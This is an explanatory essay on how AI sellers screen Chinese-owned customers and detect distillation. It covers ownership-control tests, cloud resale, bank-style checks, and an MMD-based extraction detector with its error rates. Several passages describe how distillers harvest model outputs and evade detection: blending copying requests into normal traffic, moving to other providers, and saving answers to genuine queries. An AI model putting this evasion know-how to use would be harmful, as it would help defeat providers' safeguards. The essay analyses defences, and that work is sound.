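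Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies whose "ownership structures subject them to control" from places like China, and gives ownership above 50 per cent as one example. Anthropic could therefore refuse an equal joint venture, or a start-up with a dominant Chinese shareholder at 40 per cent, although neither crosses that threshold.

The policy is less clear about several minority stakes in one company. If Tencent owned 30 per cent of a Singapore start-up and Alibaba owned 25 per cent, neither would have a majority, but together they would have 55 per cent. Anthropic's wording refers to ownership by "companies", in the plural, which suggests adding the stakes together. A share register also can't show control that comes from a contract or a loan.

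### Tracing a chain of stakes

Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 70 per cent of a software firm in Singapore. The Shenzhen company then has a 42 per cent economic interest in the firm (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42). If the firm paid $100 in dividends and the holding company paid out all it received, $42 would reach Shenzhen.

The Shenzhen company can normally choose the holding company's directors, who can use the 70 per cent stake to choose the software firm's directors. Tracing control link by link therefore shows that the Shenzhen company controls the software firm, even though its economic interest is only 42 per cent. The gap between economic interest and control grows with the length of the chain. After five links of 51 per cent each, the company at the top has an economic interest of about 3.5 per cent and can still control the company at the bottom.

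| Rule | Test | Treatment of the Singapore firm |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury sanctions | 50 per cent or more, traced link by link | Covered if the Shenzhen company is under sanctions |
| BIS affiliates rule (suspended) | 50 per cent or more, modelled on Treasury's test | Covered if the Shenzhen company is on a relevant list |
| Remote computing rule | Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Covered if the Shenzhen company is the ultimate parent |
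| Anthropic's policy | Control, including more than 50 per cent held "directly or indirectly" | Probably covered, but Anthropic gives no method of calculation |
| OpenAI's and Google's policies | No published ownership threshold | The seller decides |

Anthropic's reference to control makes link-by-link tracing the better reading of its policy. It could remove the doubt with one worked example.

Even a precise ownership test would exclude some harmless customers, such as Volvo Cars. It would also miss employees of a Chinese company who use accounts in their own names, since an individual has no parent company to trace. Such accounts are one reason Anthropic finds its ban hard to enforce.

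### Resale and cloud platforms

A provider might never deal with the final user. If a company buys Claude through a cloud platform, the platform has the billing details and usually knows the customer better than Anthropic does. Anthropic's ownership policy covers these customers too, so enforcing it depends partly on the platforms' records.

A software company may also stand between the seller and the final user. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid reselling Claude without approval, but let a customer build it into a product for its own users. Those users also have to comply with Anthropic's rules on supported regions. For example, a Singaporean company might sell 300 shops a customer-service tool that runs on Claude. Somebody would have to check who owns each shop, and a small software company is unlikely to do that well.

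### Bank-style customer checks

US law requires banks to do a version of this work. When a company opens an account, the bank generally has to identify each person who owns 25 per cent or more of the company and one person who runs it. The bank also monitors the account and reports suspicious transactions to the Treasury.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed similar checks for American cloud companies. The companies would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and of the people who owned or controlled them, again with a 25 per cent threshold. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have finished the rule.

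The proposal covered services on which customers can run their own software, such as rented servers. It probably would not have covered an ordinary API account, because the customer only sends requests to the provider's model. The remote computing rule of November 2026 requires separate checks on data-centre customers, but it is also poorly suited to API sales.

Checks on model customers therefore depend mostly on contracts. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. For its consumer plans, Anthropic shares identity data with two outside verification companies, according to ConductAtlas, which summarises companies' data practices. An identity document helps catch invented names, but it doesn't show who employs the person.

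A lower ownership threshold would make the calculation method less important. If one person owned all of the Shenzhen company in the example, their 42 per cent interest in the Singapore firm would be well above a bank's 25 per cent threshold. But banks look for individual owners, and Tencent's best-known founder, Ma Huateng, owns less than a tenth of the company. A bank might therefore record no large owner for a Tencent unit, while a model seller mainly wants to know where the parent has its headquarters.

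Bank-style checks would have changed little about the July sales, since OpenAI and Google already knew who these customers were. They would help more against false accounts and unauthorised resellers. A duty to report suspicious activity could matter more for sales made openly. OpenAI told the government about the Alibaba-affiliated users, but the published accounts don't suggest any law required it to.

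### Looking for distillation

Once a customer has an account, the provider can look for patterns in its requests. A single request to analyse sales data is no cause for concern. Anthropic looks for very large numbers of similar requests concentrated on a few skills, especially skills valuable for training another model. It also looks for groups of accounts that appear to act together. It uses classifiers (programs that sort requests into types) to detect attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning.

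These methods can wrongly flag a customer with a large, repetitive job, such as a company testing several models on the same set of problems.

The more serious limit is that sellers can't detect a customer who saves the answers to genuine questions and later trains a model on them. Only an audit of the customer's training data or a source inside the company would likely reveal this.

### Published error rates

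Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a detector that compares groups of requests. It turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar requests have similar numbers. It then compares a group of 1,500 incoming requests with groups of ordinary requests from the past, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

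MMD² = average similarity within the first group + average similarity within the second group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

When both groups contain the same kind of traffic, requests are about as similar across the groups as within them, and the result is close to zero. A group with many copying requests gives a higher result. The researchers set the alarm level by comparing ordinary groups with each other, so the detector works without examples of copying.

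The detector wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of ordinary groups. It caught every group in which copying requests made up at least a quarter, 93.7 per cent of groups when they made up a tenth, and 59 per cent when they made up a twentieth. Six other methods that the researchers adapted for comparison wrongly flagged about 7 to 17 per cent of ordinary groups.

Even the 59 per cent detection rate could be enough to monitor a large, known customer. A customer that sends 18,000 requests a day for 45 days produces 540 groups of 1,500 requests. At the rates in the study, an innocent customer would set off one or two false alarms, while one that used a twentieth of its traffic for copying would set off about 319 alarms.

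Copying is likely to be harder to detect in real traffic, however. The study used research datasets in which copying requests covered subjects such as medicine and ordinary requests included film reviews. A developer copying GPT's programming skills would send programming requests, as many ordinary customers do. Liu and colleagues found that small amounts of copying were harder to detect when the requests resembled normal ones. The 59 per cent is an average over 14 pairs of datasets, so the detector could catch some kinds of copying nearly every time and repeatedly miss others, even with more monitoring.

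Anthropic has published results from real traffic, but in less detail. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company said the amount of reasoning text distillers extract was "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

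If the same cut applied to the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, between 288,000 and 2.9 million would remain. DeepSeek's small versions of R1 needed about 800,000 examples, so the higher figure would still be enough for a useful training set, but the lower one might not be.

Anthropic can also count only the distillation it knows about. Some of the reduction could reflect copiers who became harder to identify or moved to another company's model, as DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly did with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has not published the share of all copying that it catches. That figure would be more useful, but Anthropic probably can't measure it from its own records.

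*Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent for legitimate users and bans on tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. If that rate is per request, a business that sends 18,000 requests a day could have up to 18 wrongly blocked. Anthropic may still charge for a blocked request, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026).

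A customer may not know that a safeguard has affected it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said it would limit the model's usefulness for developing competing models, and would not tell users when it did so. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Hidden limits make it harder for a copier to learn what triggers them, but a legitimate customer who is limited by mistake gets worse answers and no notice that it could appeal.

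### Whether an open customer is easier to watch

OpenAI's and Google's argument for monitoring customers who buy openly is strongest when the customer declares a narrow purpose, such as running a travel assistant. It is weaker when the customer buys a model for software development, because almost any programming task fits that description.

The strongest argument for refusing these customers is that the seller needs less evidence to act. If Anthropic finds an account that belongs to Alibaba, it can close the account without showing that Alibaba copied anything. OpenAI has to decide whether an accepted customer's traffic is suspicious enough to risk losing the business. Its contract may let it suspend the account quickly, but a sales department is likely to want better evidence before it gives up a customer worth millions of dollars a year.

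Critics of the sales also say that refusing a developer at least hinders it, because it has to find another supplier or use less reliable access. But this may hinder a company as rich as Alibaba only slightly, because there are so many other ways to reach American models.

Detection reportedly helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which is the best evidence that it can substantially set developers back. The Business Times described efforts by both OpenAI and Anthropic as slowing Chinese developers. OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned customers, so a seller can evidently use such safeguards without a complete ban.

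The dates of Anthropic's own measures also suggest that, if the main worry is copying, how well a seller detects it probably matters more than whether it refuses Chinese-owned customers. Anthropic's ownership rule had been in force for more than seven months when Alibaba's alleged campaign began in April 2026. The large reduction Anthropic reported in October came from new technical defences, which OpenAI and Google could in principle apply to customers they accept.

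Monitoring is much less useful if the worry is that the model will help China's military or industry. A programmer repairing a database for a Chinese state client may send the same requests as one repairing a database for a game, and neither has to tell OpenAI what the database is for. An ownership test would keep both from using the model, but that means refusing the game studio too.
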